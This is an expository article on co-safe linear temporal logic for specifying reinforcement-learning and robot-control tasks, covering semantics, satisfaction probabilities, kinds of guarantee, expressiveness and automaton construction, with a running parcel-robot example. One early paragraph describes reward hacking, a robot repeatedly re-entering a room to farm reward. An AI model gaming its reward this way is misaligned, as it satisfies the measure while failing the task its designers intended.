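# Co-safe linear temporal logic as a specification language for reinforcement learning and control

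## Specifying behaviour over time: the basic concepts

Co-safe linear temporal logic is a formal language for tasks whose completion an observer can recognise after finitely many steps, such as fetching a parcel and then delivering it, or reaching a charging station without touching a wall. It is a fragment of linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about how a system behaves over time. Computer scientists first used LTL to state what programs should do. Control engineers and machine-learning researchers now use it for robots and other agents, and they build algorithms that take a formula and return a way of acting. What happens next usually depends partly on chance (a wheel slips, a door won't open), so often no way of acting succeeds every time. The aim is then to maximise the probability of completing the task, or to complete it with a probability that somebody can certify.

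### Why a reward or a goal state falls short

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error in an environment it does not initially know. Researchers usually specify its task with a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the environment. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, with later rewards normally counting for less. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) call reward functions the de facto standard for specifying behaviour in the field. They also call reward engineering, or translating desired behaviour into a reward function, a difficult challenge.

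Suppose a parcel robot's state records only its position. The robot then receives a reward at the delivery point whether or not it brings the parcel. Adding a reward in the parcel room makes things worse, because the robot can keep collecting it by walking in and out. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, count it among the reasons to look beyond rewards. A single goal state, such as "be at the delivery point", is no better because it leaves out what has to happen first and what must not happen on the way.

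A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, which limits the tasks it can express. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives examples of tasks that no such reward can express, including one with the structure of an exclusive or. Suppose a task accepts any policy that turns left at one of two junctions and right at the other. If left-then-right and right-then-left are both optimal, then both turns are optimal at both junctions, so left-then-left is also optimal, even though the task forbids it. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) summarises such results as showing that each type of task studied has at least one instance that no Markov reward can express.

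A reward for delivery works in the parcel task once the state includes one more bit, which records whether the agent has the parcel. But someone has to notice that the bit is missing, and a longer task needs many such bits. An algorithm can work out from a temporal formula alone what the agent needs to remember, and can store it in a small automaton.

### Labels, traces and the four operators

Time runs in steps 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each step the system is in some state, perhaps a cell on a floor plan or a vector of positions and speeds. Formulas do not mention states directly. They use atomic propositions, basic statements that are true or false in each state. The parcel task needs three: p, true where the robot picks up the parcel; d, true at the delivery point; and u, true on the stairs. A labelling function assigns to each state its label, the set of propositions true there. A run of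 the system is an infinite sequence of states, and the matching sequence of labels is its trace. (A robot that has finished its work simply repeats its last label for ever.)

LTL joins propositions with the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or), and adds four temporal operators:

- X φ, "next": φ holds one step from now. X d means that the robot is at the delivery point at the next step.
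- F φ, "eventually": φ holds now or at some later step. F d means that the robot gets to the delivery point sooner or later.
- G φ, "always": φ holds now and at every later step. G ¬u means that the robot never sets foot on the stairs.
- φ U ψ, "until": ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that. ¬u U d means that the robot reaches the delivery point and keeps off the stairs until it does.

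X and U suffice to define the rest, as in the semantics that Vardi (2008), in *From Church and Prior to PSL*, sets out. Write τ, i ⊨ φ for "φ holds at step i of the trace τ". Then:

- τ, i ⊨ a, for an atomic proposition a, if a belongs to the label at step i;
- τ, i ⊨ X φ if τ, i+1 ⊨ φ;
- τ, i ⊨ φ U ψ if there is some j ≥ i with τ, j ⊨ ψ, and τ, k ⊨ φ for every k with i ≤ k < j.

The connectives have their usual meaning at each step. F φ abbreviates true U φ, and G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0.

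Newcomers often misread φ U ψ, which requires ψ to hold eventually. A robot that avoids the stairs for ever but never delivers therefore violates ¬u U d. The formula does not require φ to hold at the step where ψ becomes true, so if ψ holds straight away, φ need never hold.

Yang and colleagues write three standard control tasks as short formulas: keeping a pole balanced on a cart is G up, getting a car to the top of a hill is F goal, and swinging up a pendulum and holding it there is F G up. Manganaris and colleagues give an office robot a longer list of requirements. It must visit two offices infinitely often (G F for each), stay out of the conference room whenever that room is busy, and go to the break room at least once. The robot can only ever finish the last of these, the trip to the break room, and the co-safe fragment expresses tasks of this kind.

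Nesting puts events in order. F p ∧ F d holds even if the robot calls at the delivery point empty-handed and picks up the parcel afterwards. F (p ∧ F d) excludes this, because F d must hold at the very step where p does, and F concerns only the present and the future. Now replace each F by an until that keeps the robot off the stairs:

¬u U (p ∧ (¬u U d))

The robot avoids the stairs until it picks up the parcel, and keeps avoiding them until it delivers the parcel. After delivery it may go anywhere.

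### Where the logic comes from

Temporal logic began in philosophy, with Arthur Prior's work of the 1950s on free will and foreknowledge, and Hans Kamp added a form of "until" in a 1968 dissertation. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) applied temporal logic to programs, which Vardi calls the "big bang". Most earlier work on correctness dealt with programs that take an input, compute and stop. An operating system should not stop, so Pnueli stated correctness as a claim about the entire run, either invariance (a property holds throughout) or eventuality (whenever one situation arises, another follows sooner or later). The paper's logic had only F and G; "next" and "until" came later, as Vardi notes in *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic*. Pnueli listed robot-driving programs among the systems the approach covers. In the same year, *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess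 Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divided the properties to prove into safety, that something will not happen, and liveness, that something must happen. Lamport later explained safety as a generalisation of the older notion that a program gives a correct result if it stops, and liveness as a generalisation of the notion that it does stop.

All of these methods checked programs that had already been written. In 1957, the logician Alonzo Church had posed the more ambitious problem of constructing a circuit from its specification. Robotics researchers took up this idea, known as synthesis. In *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) automatically generated a robot's controller from a task written in a fragment of LTL, with a guarantee that it would work in every admissible environment. In their review *Synthesis for Robots*, Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian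 and Raman (2018) describe such methods as producing either a controller that is correct by construction or a proof that the task is impossible. When the model includes chance, most tasks are possible but cannot be guaranteed.

### Decision processes, policies and satisfaction probability

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model for choosing actions whose outcomes are random. It has a set S of states, a set A of actions, an initial state, and a function P that gives a probability distribution over the next state for every state and action. A policy is a rule that chooses actions, possibly at random, based on what has happened so far. The robot needs memory because in the hallway it should turn one way before it has the parcel and the other way afterwards.

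Once the policy is fixed, only chance remains, and every run has its place in a single probability distribution. The satisfaction probability of a formula φ under a policy π is the probability that the run's trace satisfies φ:

Pr_π(φ) = P(w : L(w) ⊨ φ)

Here w is the infinite sequence of states and L(w) is its trace. The definition also applies to systems with continuous states. Yang and colleagues define an LTL objective as maximising this number. Each run counts as 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not, regardless of how close it comes or how quickly it succeeds.

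### The running example

The parcel robot starts outside the parcel room and tries the door. With probability 0.2 the room is locked for good, and the robot waits outside for ever. Otherwise, the robot picks up the parcel at the next step and chooses a route. The corridor takes 1 step and ends at the delivery point with probability 0.9 and on the stairs with probability 0.1. The detour takes 10 steps and always ends at the delivery point. Once the robot reaches the delivery point or the stairs, it stays there.

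Only four different runs are possible. In the table, ∅ stands for an empty label.

| Run | Trace | ¬u U (p ∧ (¬u U d)) | Probability if the robot takes the corridor | Probability if it takes the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room locked | ∅, ∅, ∅, … | violated | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Corridor, arrives | ∅, {p}, {d}, {d}, … | satisfied | 0.72 | 0 |
| Corridor, stairs | ∅, {p}, {u}, {u}, … | violated | 0.08 | 0 |
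| Detour | ∅, {p}, nine times ∅, {d}, {d}, … | satisfied | 0 | 0.8 |

The corridor policy has satisfaction probability 0.72 and the detour policy 0.8. A policy that picks the route by tossing a coin has a probability between these two values. The lock prevents any policy from exceeding 0.8.

A plausible reward function, which gives the robot 10 for a delivery and subtracts 1 per step, leads to different behaviour. Once the robot holds the parcel, the corridor has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 and the detour 10 − 10 = 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the corridor and ends up on the stairs one time in ten. The detour has the higher expected return only if the delivery reward exceeds 90, and a designer who does not know the probabilities cannot calculate this threshold in advance.

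Rewards derived from a formal specification can go wrong in a similar way. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses scores that measure by how wide a margin a run meets its specification. A policy that scores 10 in nine runs out of ten and fails with a score of 0 in the tenth has a higher average score than one that always succeeds with a score of 1 (9 against 1), but a lower probability of success. The paper derives a lower bound on that probability, the average score divided by the highest possible score, but the bound is only 0.1 for the policy that never fails.

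### Five meanings of "guaranteed"

Papers in this field promise guarantees, and the word covers at least five different claims.

In classical verification, Vardi defines a system as satisfying a formula if all its traces do, so a single bad trace refutes the claim, however unlikely that trace is. No policy for the parcel robot can guarantee success on every run, since the room may be locked. Once the robot has the parcel, though, taking the detour guarantees the rest of the task on every run.

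Satisfaction with probability 1 is a little weaker. Yang and colleagues describe a small MDP in which the right action leads to the target with some fixed probability q and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The chance of still waiting after n attempts is (1 − q)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero, so an agent that keeps trying reaches the target with probability 1. A run in which the agent waits for ever still exists, but it has probability zero. If the parcel-room door stuck but gave way with probability 0.8 at each push, a robot that kept pushing and then took the detour would have the same guarantee.

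When no policy is certain to succeed, a method can still guarantee the highest achievable probability of success, which in our example is the detour policy's 0.8. *Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning* (Xuan and Wang, 2026) gives a learning algorithm for this goal that provably stops at an optimal policy in a finite MDP. An optimal policy can still fail most of the time. If the room were locked nine times in ten, the optimal policy would succeed only one time in ten.

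An engineer who has to approve a robot will probably want instead a guarantee that the satisfaction probability is at least some computed λ. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses essentially the notation P≥λ(φ) for such claims. The corridor and detour policies both meet the bound 0.7, but only the detour policy meets 0.75. The bound need not be tight, nor the policy optimal. Someone who knows only that the room is locked at most a quarter of the time can certify 0.75 for the detour without knowing the exact probability. The certificate depends on the model being correct, so it is invalid if the room is in fact locked every other day.

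Often nobody has a trustworthy model, only data, and then the bound itself becomes uncertain. Badings, Gracia and colleagues (2026), in *DARSY*, present a software tool for this situation. From N sampled transitions of an unknown system it computes a policy π and a bound λ such that

P^N { Pr_π(φ) ≥ λ } ≥ 1 − β

The inner probability in this line concerns the robot's runs, and the outer one concerns the sample. β caps the chance of drawing a sample so misleading that the bound is false. Suppose the room was open on 80 of 100 independent earlier runs, and the detour is known to be reliable. A standard exact calculation for proportions then gives a λ of just over 0.70 at 97.5 percent confidence, below the true value of 0.8. Badings and colleagues point out that no method working from a finite sample can avoid the outer probability, though the user can set the confidence very close to 1. For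 the same data, higher confidence gives a lower λ.

Guarantees of this last kind are called "probably approximately correct" (PAC), but the term has a second meaning. Yang and colleagues call an algorithm PAC if, with confidence at least 1 − δ, it returns a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the highest achievable one. Here ε limits the distance from the best policy, whereas λ limits how often the robot fails. If a room is locked nine times in ten, a policy within 0.01 of the optimum still leaves about nine parcels in ten undelivered.

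## What a co-safe formula can and cannot say

Every guarantee in the previous section concerns an infinite trace, but an observer only ever sees a finite prefix. For some formulas, a long enough prefix of a satisfying run confirms that the robot has completed the task, while for others no prefix is enough. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) gives the standard definitions behind this distinction.

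### Good and bad prefixes

Let L be a set of infinite traces. A finite sequence of labels, x, is a good prefix for L if every infinite trace that begins with x is in L, and a bad prefix if no such trace is in L. Any finite extension of a good prefix is also a good prefix, and the same holds for bad prefixes. L is a co-safety language if every trace in L has a good prefix, and a safety language if every trace outside L has a bad prefix. A formula is co-safe if the set of traces that satisfy it is a co-safety language, and it is a safety formula if that set is a safety language.

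Every sequence that satisfies a co-safe formula has a good prefix, but a sequence that violates one may have no bad prefix. For the parcel formula ¬u U (p ∧ (¬u U d)), the sequence ∅, {p}, {d} is a good prefix, since nothing later can undo the delivery, and ∅, {p}, {u} is a bad prefix. A finite sequence of empty labels is neither, however long it is. The robot outside the locked room therefore violates the formula without ever producing a bad prefix, because the definition covers all continuations, including those in which the door opens. Someone who knows that the door will stay locked can conclude that the task is lost, but only from a model of the building, not from the labels.

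A trace satisfies φ exactly when it violates ¬φ, so the good prefixes for φ are the bad prefixes for ¬φ, and φ is co-safe if and only if ¬φ is a safety formula. For example, the negation of F d is G ¬d. Negating an until requires the operator "release", written α R β, which means that β holds up to and including the first step at which α holds, or for ever if α never holds. The negation of ¬u U d is u R ¬d, which forbids delivery up to and including the first time step at which the robot is on the stairs. An algorithm that detects violations of u R ¬d therefore also detects completions of ¬u U d.

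### The grammar and why it works

These definitions concern what a formula means. A designer also needs a way to recognise a co-safe formula by looking at it, and syntactically co-safe LTL (scLTL) provides one. Its formulas are those that the following grammar generates, where a is any atomic proposition:

φ ::= true | a | ¬a | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ U φ | F φ

Badings and colleagues leave F out of their grammar, which doesn't limit what the grammar can express because U can express F. The grammar has no G or R, and it allows negation only directly before a proposition. Unrestricted negation would bring G back, since ¬F ¬safe means the same as G safe.

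In *A first-order logic characterization of safety and co-safety languages*, Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues (2022) prove by induction that every trace that satisfies a co-safe formula has a good prefix. The first label shows whether a proposition or its negation holds. For X φ, an observer waits one step longer than for φ. For a disjunction, the observer waits until one side is confirmed, and for a conjunction, until both are.

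If the until formula φ U ψ holds, then ψ holds at some step j and φ holds at each of the j steps before it. Each of these j + 1 obligations has a finite prefix that settles it, and the longest of these prefixes settles the whole formula. G φ instead requires φ to hold at every step. Even if a finite prefix settles each of these obligations, there are infinitely many of them, so there may be no step at which the observer can stop.

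### Tasks the fragment expresses

The table lists some common tasks. X^K stands for K nested "next" operators.

| Task | Formula |
|---|---|
| Reach the goal | F g |
| Reach the goal, keeping off the stairs until then | ¬u U g |
| Visit a and, then or later, b | F (a ∧ F b) |
| Visit a before ever visiting b, then visit b | ¬b U (a ∧ ¬b ∧ F b) |
| Visit a and b in any order | F a ∧ F b |
| Reach the goal within K steps | g ∨ X g ∨ … ∨ X^K g |
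| Stay safe from step 0 to step K | safe ∧ X safe ∧ … ∧ X^K safe |

Designers can combine these patterns. Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024), in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, give a robot the task of collecting an orange flag and a blue flag in either order while avoiding a yellow one:

¬y U ((o ∧ (¬y U b)) ∨ (b ∧ (¬y U o)))

The formula lists both orders in which the robot can collect the flags. A shorter formula, (¬y U o) ∧ (¬y U b), is equivalent, because the half for the flag collected second forbids yellow until the robot has both flags.

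Conditional duties take more care. Suppose a robot has to reach a goal g, and if it has been in water (w) it must dry itself on a carpet (c) before it gets there. A first attempt might be F g ∧ G (w → (¬g U c)), which contains G and is not co-safe. But the duty matters only until the robot reaches the goal, so an until can replace the "always":

(¬w ∨ (¬g U c)) U g

The part in brackets is the implication w → (¬g U c), rewritten so that negation applies only to propositions. The sequence {w}, {c}, {g} is a good prefix. So is ∅, {g}, because the robot has to dry off only if it gets wet. The sequence {w}, {g} is a bad prefix, and so is {w}, {c}, {w}, {g}, because the robot got wet again after drying.

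The same rewriting fails when the condition itself extends over time. "If the robot ever enters the water, it must at some point visit the carpet" is F w → F c, which is equivalent to G ¬w ∨ F c. A robot that stays dry forever and never visits the carpet satisfies this formula, but an observer can never be sure that it will stay dry.

### Tasks no co-safe formula expresses

A property is not co-safe if some trace satisfies it but every prefix of that trace can be extended to one that violates it. This rules out permanent avoidance, G safe, because the next step may be unsafe after any number of safe ones. It rules out endless patrol, such as visiting two offices infinitely often, because the robot can stop patrolling after any number of rounds. It also rules out eventual stability, F G up, because a pendulum can still fall and stay down however long it has stood upright. The argument depends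 only on the traces, so writing these properties as different formulas would not make them co-safe.

A small addition can make a task no longer co-safe. If the building's owner wants the parcel robot never to use the stairs, even after delivery, the specification must include the conjunct G ¬u. Delivery then no longer completes the task, because the robot could still use the stairs later.

Time limits can make some properties co-safe. No finite run can violate the requirement that every request eventually gets an answer, G (request → F answer), because the answer could still come later. Kupferman notes in *Variations on Safety* that designers can often put a fixed limit on such a wait. "Every request gets an answer within five steps" is a safety formula, since a request still unanswered after five steps proves a violation. To make it co-safe as well, the designer must limit how long the system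 has to keep answering requests.

### The safety–progress hierarchy

Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli arranged temporal properties in a hierarchy of classes. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues, 2026) describes six of them, and Yang and colleagues add finitary formulas as the most restricted class. The older name for co-safety is "guarantee", but a policy may have any probability, from 0 to 1, of satisfying a guarantee formula.

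| Class | What its formulas require | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finitary | Something that a fixed number of steps always settles | a ∧ X a |
| Guarantee (co-safety) | Something happens at least once | F goal |
| Safety | Something never happens | G safe |
| Obligation | A Boolean combination of guarantee and safety | F d ∧ G ¬u |
| Recurrence | Something happens infinitely often | G F office |
| Persistence | From some step on, something holds for ever | F G up |
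| Reactivity | A Boolean combination of recurrence and persistence | G F request → G F answer |

The guarantee and safety classes both contain the finitary class, but neither contains the other. The obligation class contains both and is contained in both the recurrence and persistence classes. Every LTL formula is equivalent to one in the reactivity class.

The formula F goal is co-safe but not finitary, because no fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it holds. However large H is, a robot that has not reached the goal in its first H steps may reach it at the next step or never. Adding a deadline of K steps makes the formula finitary, because the first K steps determine whether the robot arrived in time. Safety for K steps is finitary for the same reason.

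Kupferman relates these classes using a distance between traces. Two traces that first differ at position n are 1/2ⁿ apart, so traces that share a long prefix are close. Co-safety languages are the open sets under this distance, because every trace close enough to a satisfying one shares its good prefix and therefore satisfies the formula. Safety languages are the closed sets, and the languages that are both open and closed are exactly the bounded ones, for which a fixed number of steps is enough to decide whether a trace belongs to the language.

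If a formula is both co-safe and safe, every trace has a prefix that decides whether the trace satisfies the formula, and a single bound on the length of that prefix holds for all traces. Suppose there were no such bound. Then there would be undecided prefixes of every length. Since there are only finitely many labels, infinitely many of these prefixes start with the same label, infinitely many of those share a second label, and so on. These labels form an infinite trace that no prefix decides, which is a contradiction. In reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues prove that only formulas with such a bound, called finitary, allow a PAC guarantee when the learner knows nothing about the environment.

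### Co-safe by meaning and co-safe by form

Every scLTL formula is co-safe, but some co-safe formulas lie outside the grammar. Often the difference is trivial. ¬G ¬d breaks the rule about negation, and moving the negations inward turns it into F d. In other cases the G is real but has no effect. Kupferman and Vardi construct a safety formula of this kind, and its negation amounts to the following:

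F a ∧ F b ∧ (F (a ∧ G F ¬c) ∨ F (b ∧ G F c))

The formula [F(a ∧ G F ¬c) ∨ F(b ∧ G F c)] ∧ F a ∧ F b is equivalent to F a ∧ F b, although it appears to combine reaching with endless patrol. Suppose a and b both occur on a trace. If c is false infinitely often, then G F ¬c holds at every step, including the one where a holds, so the first half of the bracket is true. Otherwise c is true infinitely often, and the second half is true by the same argument applied to b. Any prefix that contains both a and b is therefore good, but a procedure that tries to discharge the formula operator by operator will never finish, because no finite prefix settles G F. Kupferman and Vardi call the corresponding safety formulas "pathologically safe", consider them needlessly complicated and do not expect them to appear often in practice.

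Deciding whether an arbitrary LTL formula φ is co-safe is PSPACE-complete. It can be done in memory polynomial in the length of φ, but all known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. The test is whether φ is false on every trace whose prefixes all have some continuation that violates φ. Checking a formula against the scLTL grammar, by contrast, takes a single pass through the formula.

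A designer who uses only the grammar does not lose any co-safe tasks, because every co-safe LTL formula has an equivalent in the syntactic fragment. By duality, the same holds for safety formulas and their syntactic fragment, though *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) describes that question as open to the best of its authors' knowledge. Cimatti and colleagues trace the result to a 1992 paper by Chang, Manna and Pnueli, which only sketched the proof and relied on translations scattered over other publications. They found authors still presenting the problem as open in 2021, and they supply a self-contained proof.

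That proof also shows what co-safe LTL tasks look like. Each is equivalent to a finite list of alternatives of the form

A₀ ∧ X (B₀ U (A₁ ∧ X (B₁ U (A₂ ∧ …))))

where every A and B concerns only the label at a single step. Each alternative is an itinerary, with waypoints A and a condition B to maintain between one waypoint and the next. Even the water task, in which the robot may get wet and dry itself any number of times, comes down to two cases:

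(¬w U g) ∨ (¬g U (c ∧ (g ∨ X (¬w U g))))

The robot either reaches the goal without entering the water, or stays out of the water from its last visit to the carpet until it reaches the goal.

The result concerns what scLTL can express, not how concisely it can do so. The proof goes through a fragment of first-order logic, and translating from that fragment back into scLTL can produce formulas whose size grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Cimatti and colleagues leave open whether a polynomial-size translation exists.

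### When the trace itself is finite

A training episode in reinforcement learning usually ends after a limited number of steps, and many robots stop when they have finished. LTL on finite traces (LTLf) uses the operators of LTL but evaluates them on a trace with a last step. "Always" then means "until the end", and "eventually" means "by the end of the run".

"Next" has two versions. The strong one, X φ, requires a next step at which φ holds. The weak one, N φ, requires φ at the next step only if there is one. At the last step X φ and X ¬φ are both false, so ¬X φ is no longer equivalent to X ¬φ, as *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) points out. The negation of X φ is N ¬φ.

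N false holds only at the last step, so a formula can refer to the end of the run. Cimatti and colleagues use this to write G φ as φ U (φ ∧ N false), which turns "always" into a task the robot can finish. The upper classes of the hierarchy also collapse on finite traces, where G F a and F G a both mean that a holds at the last step. A designer therefore cannot specify endless patrol or lasting stability by writing the usual formula in LTLf.

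For scLTL, the finite and infinite readings agree closely. Weinhuber and colleagues show that a co-safe formula in their syntactic class, which contains scLTL, holds on an infinite trace exactly when some finite prefix satisfies it as an LTLf formula with strong "next". They call the first step at which this happens the completion index. For the parcel formula, the index is 2 if the robot gets through the corridor, 11 if it takes the detour, and infinite if the room is locked. Once the finite reading is true, it stays true, but it may become true slightly later than necessary. For example, {d} is already a good prefix for d ∧ (X u ∨ X ¬u), since the robot will be either on the stairs or off them at the next step, but the finite reading becomes true only at that step.

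An LTLf formula can become false after being true, so the result depends on when it is evaluated. Suppose a robot delivers at step 2, walks onto the stairs at step 5 and switches off at step 10. The formula F d ∧ G ¬u, which requires a delivery and forbids the stairs, is true at step 2 but false at the end of the run. If the designer asks only that some prefix of the trace satisfy the formula, the robot has succeeded, and the task is equivalent to the scLTL formula ¬u U (d ∧ ¬u).

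*LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications for Reachability and Safety Properties* (2023) writes ∃φ for the requirement that some non-empty prefix satisfies φ, and ∀φ for the requirement that every non-empty prefix does. Cimatti and colleagues prove in effect that the ∃ form yields exactly the co-safe properties of LTL. The ∀ form covers all of LTL's safety properties, according to a theorem that *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (2023) restates. Weinhuber and colleagues work with an extension, LTLf+, which can also require that infinitely many prefixes satisfy a formula, or that all but finitely many do. These two additions give it the full expressive power of LTL.

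Translating a co-safe formula into LTLf requires choosing correctly between the strong and weak "next" operators. If safety for K steps is written with the strong operator, the run must last until step K. With the weak operator, a run that ends early also counts as safe. If the designer requires only that some prefix satisfy the weak version, a single safe label at step 0 is enough, so the task counts as complete before the robot moves.

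## Turning a co-safe formula into a finite automaton

An observer can recognise a good prefix without storing the whole run. In the parcel task, the observer only needs to know whether the robot has the parcel, has delivered it, or has failed the task by stepping on the stairs. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) records this kind of information in its state. It has a finite set of states, an initial state, a set of accepting states, and a function that gives the next state for each state and label. The automaton reads the trace label by label and accepts when it has read a good prefix.

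### Rewriting the formula after each label

The standard way to build this automaton is formula progression, which rewrites the formula after each label into what remains to be done. Write prog(φ, σ) for the result of progressing φ through the label σ. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Formulas and Reward Machines* (2021) lists the rules, which go back to the planning researchers Bacchus and Kabanza:

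- prog(a, σ) is true if the proposition a belongs to σ and false if it does not, and prog(¬a, σ) is the reverse;
- prog(φ ∧ ψ, σ) = prog(φ, σ) ∧ prog(ψ, σ), and likewise for ∨;
- prog(X φ, σ) = φ;
- prog(φ U ψ, σ) = prog(ψ, σ) ∨ (prog(φ, σ) ∧ φ U ψ).

The rule for X drops the operator, because the next step is now the current one. The rule for φ U ψ requires that either ψ holds from this step, or φ holds from this step and the whole until formula carries over to the next. Since F φ is short for true U φ, it progresses to prog(φ, σ) ∨ F φ. A trace with first label σ satisfies φ exactly when the rest of the trace satisfies prog(φ, σ).

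To apply the rules to the parcel formula, write B for ¬u U d and A for the whole formula, ¬u U (p ∧ B). Suppose the robot picks up the parcel, so the label is {p}. Then p progresses to true, B to B, and ¬u to true, and the rule for U gives

prog(A, {p}) = (true ∧ B) ∨ (true ∧ A) = B ∨ A

B is the remaining delivery. A is still there because the robot could also satisfy the formula by picking up a parcel again later. A is redundant, since every trace that satisfies A also satisfies B.

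If the robot spends another step in the parcel room, the rules give B ∨ (B ∨ A), and the formula keeps growing for as long as the robot stays there. An algorithm therefore has to recognise when two formulas are equivalent. In *One Theorem to Rule Them All*, Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert (2018) replace the largest subformulas that are not conjunctions or disjunctions with Boolean variables, then merge formulas that are equivalent as Boolean expressions. B ∨ (B ∨ A) and B ∨ A are equivalent in this sense. Merging leaves four formulas, which are the states of the DFA.

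| State | Remaining formula | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| No parcel (initial) | A | Accepted if p and d both hold; otherwise trapped if u holds; otherwise parcel held if p holds; otherwise no parcel |
| Parcel held | B ∨ A | Accepted if d holds; otherwise trapped if u holds; otherwise parcel held |
| Accepted | true | Accepted, whatever the label |
| Trapped | false | Trapped, whatever the label |

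In the robot's building, no two of the propositions hold in the same place, but the DFA still has a transition for each of the eight possible labels. For instance, {d, u} leads from "parcel held" to "accepted", because the formula does not require ¬u at the step of delivery.

The corridor run ∅, {p}, {d} moves the automaton from "no parcel" to "parcel held" to "accepted". If the robot ends up on the stairs, the automaton enters "trapped" and never leaves. If the robot remains outside the locked room, the automaton stays in "no parcel" forever.

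### Why a finite automaton is enough

Esparza and colleagues state that, for formulas built without G, R or other operators that can hold forever, a trace satisfies the formula exactly when progression reaches "true" after finitely many labels. The automaton therefore accepts a trace exactly when it reaches one state, "true".

The weak until is an example of what goes wrong for general LTL. The formula a W b means a U b ∨ G a, so it also allows a to hold for ever without b. W has the same progression rule as U, so on a trace where a always holds and b never does, both a U b and a W b progress to themselves at every step. Yet the trace violates a U b and satisfies a W b. A run that never reaches a verdict therefore has to count as a failure for a co-safe formula and as a success for a safety formula written in the dual grammar. Esparza and colleagues show that neither convention works for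 a formula like F G ((a U b) ∨ c), which nests both kinds of operator.

Automata on infinite words handle these cases by basing acceptance on which states recur. A Büchi automaton accepts if its run passes through accepting states infinitely often. For G F office, the automaton can have just two states, "just visited" and "still waiting", and it accepts if the run visits the first infinitely often. A Rabin automaton can also require that the run visit certain states only finitely often.

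Weinhuber and colleagues note that translating general LTL into deterministic automata takes doubly exponential time. Restricting the logic to co-safe formulas does not improve the worst case, since they can also need deterministic automata of doubly exponential size. But the restriction simplifies planning, because a planner who combines the automaton with an MDP only has to compute the probability of reaching an accepting state.

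### How large the automaton can become

Progression produces only and/or combinations of the original formula's subformulas. If n of these subformulas are not themselves conjunctions or disjunctions, there are at most 2^(2ⁿ) combinations that differ as Boolean expressions. The parcel formula has five such subformulas (A, B, ¬u, p and d), so the bound is 2³², or more than four billion, but only four combinations arise.

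Kupferman and Vardi prove that an automaton accepting exactly the bad prefixes of a safety formula of length n needs at most 2^(2^O(n)) states, and that some formulas come close to this bound, requiring at least 2^(2^Ω(√n)). By duality, the same bounds hold for the good prefixes of co-safe formulas. The upper bound comes from two exponential steps. The first turns the formula into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same label and accepts if some sequence of choices succeeds. The second replaces its states with sets of states to track all the choices at once.

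The lower bound uses traces over four letters: 0, 1, # and &. A trace begins with a list of binary words of length n, separated by #, followed by & and one more word of the same length. The formula requires this last word to be in the list. Any word may follow &, so when the automaton reads &, its state must record which words have already appeared. There are 2ⁿ words and therefore 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets of them, which is 16 for n = 2 and more than four billion for n = 5.

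The formula's length grows only as roughly n², because it compares the two words bit by bit, and comparing the i-th bits takes i nested "next" operators. This quadratic growth is why the bound contains a square root. Kupferman and Vardi write the formula with G, but it can be written with untils instead, and two propositions can encode the four letters. The bound therefore also applies to scLTL.

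A nondeterministic automaton could avoid the large memory by guessing which word in the list will return and storing only that one. Kupferman and Vardi rule this out by changing the formula slightly, so that traces with no complete binary word after the & also satisfy it. A list of all 2ⁿ words followed by & is then already a good prefix, because no continuation can violate the formula. To accept at that point, even a nondeterministic automaton has to check that no word is missing.

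### Tight and fine automata

The tight automaton in this example is large because it accepts every good prefix and so must accept as early as possible. A fine automaton also accepts only good prefixes, but it needs to accept just one for each satisfying trace. In the example, it can wait n more letters and then compare one word.

In *On the Construction of Fine Automata for Safety Properties*, Kupferman and Lampert describe the same contrast with single letters 1, …, n instead of the words. A fine nondeterministic automaton that waits for the letter after the symbol & needs a number of states proportional to n, whereas a tight one needs at least 2ⁿ.

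Informative prefixes give a general way to build fine automata. A prefix is informative if every requirement of the formula is settled by the time the prefix ends. To check this, an observer lists what is due at each step. For the parcel formula and the prefix ∅, {p}, {d}, the list is:

- at step 0: A, and so ¬u;
- at step 1: A, and so p and B, and for B also ¬u;
- at step 2: B, and so d;
- after step 2: nothing.

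The labels meet all these requirements and nothing remains to be satisfied, so the prefix is informative. The check takes time proportional to the length of the prefix times the length of the formula and needs no automaton, which is convenient for runtime monitors.

A good prefix need not be informative. For the earlier example d ∧ (X u ∨ X ¬u), the good prefix {d} does not show whether X u or X ¬u holds, so the shortest informative prefixes are one step longer. Every trace that satisfies an scLTL formula has an informative prefix (Kupferman and Vardi prove the dual), so an automaton that accepts exactly the informative prefixes is fine. A nondeterministic one needs only 2^O(n) states. The automaton is also tight if every good prefix is informative, as with the parcel formula.

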